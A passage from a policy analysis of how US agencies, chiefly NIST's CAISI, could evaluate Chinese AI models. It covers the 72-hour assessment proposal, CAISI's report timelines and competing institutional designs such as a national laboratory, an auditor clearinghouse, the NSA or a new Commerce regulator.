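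NIST is also trying to help other organizations run tests. Its draft AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organization's needs, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital or bank might find this more useful than a national ranking, but it won't help much with comparisons with China, because scores are hard to compare when each organization designs its own test.

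### Keeping a continuous record

A new benchmark needs results from some older models so that its scores can be linked to those from earlier benchmarks. Open-weight models are easy to keep, but companies eventually withdraw closed models, so CAISI should ask them to keep a few old versions available for testing.

The scale has to stay the same too. 400 points multiply the odds by nine in the V4 report and by ten in the GLM-5.2 report. The difference may only be rounding, but NIST should number the versions of its scale and republish old scores whenever the scale changes.

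Before publication, reviewers from outside the center should see the private tasks and a sample of the model's work, after agreeing to keep them secret. Most reviewers would need to be paid, unlike the cryptographers in NIST's cipher contest, and CAISI should avoid people with a stake in the results.

CAISI can publish reports without new legal powers, but it has no protection if the White House tells it to stop. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) supports a bill that would require the commerce secretary to report every year on China's AI capabilities, partly to guide export controls. CNAS would prefer two reports a year. Even that is slow for benchmark scores, because at the recent pace a frontier model's odds of solving a given task rise almost sixfold in six months. Twice-yearly reports would work better for slower-moving subjects such as chip production.

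Finally, a standards body would need to retire old tests. CAISI's suite still included OTIS-AIME in July, although the benchmark was already saturated. NIST could announce a rule in advance, such as dropping a benchmark once the three best models all exceed 95%. It could also publish private tasks after retiring them, so that outsiders could check the earlier scores.

### Could Commerce do it in 72 hours?

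CNAS wants Commerce to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release, and to give officials any classified findings within 96 hours. The rule would apply to new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. Each assessment would include tests for hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship. CNAS says CAISI can already work this fast if the department's leaders tell it to, but asks Congress for $10 million to $20 million a year for the Chinese evaluations alone.

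The center's record so far is much slower:

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |

CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 a week after the model's release, so CNAS was unfair to it in complaining in June that all of Commerce's assessments had come weeks or months late. But the report would still have missed a 72-hour deadline by four days, and it left out hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship, the three subjects CNAS considers essential.

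CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, after 22 days, and NIST published it nine days later. A deadline would probably shorten the nine-day wait, since it involved no more testing. It would shorten the first 22 days less, because engineers have to get an unfamiliar model working, investigate odd results and look for cheating.

Rushed tests would also tend to make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because a badly configured model usually scores too low. An American agency should be especially careful to avoid this bias.

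The number of reports is another problem. If each of the seven developers has three major releases a year, Commerce would have to produce 21 assessments annually. CAISI and its successor published about six on Chinese models in the year starting September 2025.

A short preliminary report within 72 hours still seems feasible for an open-weight model if the tests are automatic and ready beforehand. It could cover hijacking, jailbreaking, censorship and a few capability tests, with wide margins of error. A full report could follow about three weeks later. The 72 hours should start when the weights are released, because private tasks shouldn't go through a Chinese company's servers. NIST should also expect to make corrections, since it updated its page on CAISI's V4 evaluation the day after publishing it.

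### Who should do the testing?

Two House committees have asked for more of this work. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the committees made 12 recommendations in their November investigation. The one closest to CAISI's job is to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Others would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. The list would help testers decide which models to examine first.

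People in Washington have proposed several kinds of organization for the job:

| Design | Can it compel access? | Can it keep secrets? | Can it hire experts? | Independent of industry? | Independent of politics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI today | No | Yes, with help for classified work | Some | Partly | Very little |
| National AI laboratory | No | Yes | More easily | Mostly | Partly |
| Clearinghouse | No | Depends on its auditors | Yes, through private firms | Partly | Partly |
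| National Security Agency (NSA) | Not under the June order | Yes | For hacking | Mostly | Very little |
| New Commerce regulator | Yes, in the United States | Probably | Federal pay limits apply | Depends on its staff and rules | Very little |

The simplest option is to strengthen CAISSI. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise its funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. This would make it harder for a president to abolish the center, but wouldn't by itself stop the White House from choosing its director or delaying a report. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million, slightly more than the British institute gets. It would also move the center out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license private auditors.

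Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, War or State department, because Commerce's mission to promote growth can conflict with finding fault in American products. The center's priorities already reflect this conflict. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed both tracking competition with China and supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. But the Energy and War departments have their own uses for AI, and all three departments answer to the same president as Commerce.

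The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national AI laboratory that Commerce would fund and an outside organization would run, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and offer researchers the freedom to publish, which many lack at AI companies. A small version would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation's model for a full version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

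The laboratory would be the best way to get more skilled people, but it wouldn't replace CAISI. The rules for such laboratories require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the work, and the federation expects CAISI to help oversee the laboratory. Commerce would also control the funding, and unless the contract guaranteed the right to publish, it could stop the laboratory from publishing as easily as it can stop its own staff.

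In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support it. Under the January rule, chip exporters choose and pay their own testers. Assigned auditors would have less reason to be lenient, because they wouldn't depend on a particular customer for their next contract.

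The clearinghouse would still depend on the industry as a whole for money, and companies could leave if they disliked the results. DeepSeek is unlikely to join, so the government would have to pay for audits of Chinese models. The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies. But its clearinghouse would need government oversight, so some political pressure could reach the auditors indirectly.

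The NSA is the strongest candidate for keeping secrets. It has classified facilities and knows far more than NIST about real attacks. It could also test whether a model knows or might leak classified information. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that companies would struggle to measure this themselves. But the June order leaves developers free to refuse testing, and the NSA publishes little about its work. Foreign buyers would also have even more reason to doubt an intelligence agency's scores for Chinese products than NIST's. It makes most sense for the NSA to test classified hacking work and for another body to handle public comparisons.

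A tester could compel access only under new legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

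Evaluators inside the companies would see more than CAISI does now, including model versions that developers never release. They would need strict rules about confidentiality and about taking jobs with the companies they inspect. A developer that lends a model voluntarily can use the results to fix it, but under compulsory testing, a developer that faces a ban for scoring too high on hacking has a reason to hide what its model can do. The regulator could reduce this problem by leaving the scoring to NIST and making only the legal decisions itself.

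A US regulator could demand better access to the American models in a comparison, but it couldn't make a company in China hand over an unreleased model. To assess Chinese models, the government would still depend on published weights, online services and intelligence.

The larger changes would also take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and recent government-sponsored laboratories have taken about as long to set up. Tests that the best models can barely begin to solve today could be saturated by then, judging by the table of benchmark lifetimes above. CAISI would have to write the replacements in the meantime, so more money for task writers is worth having even if Congress eventually gives the job to someone else.
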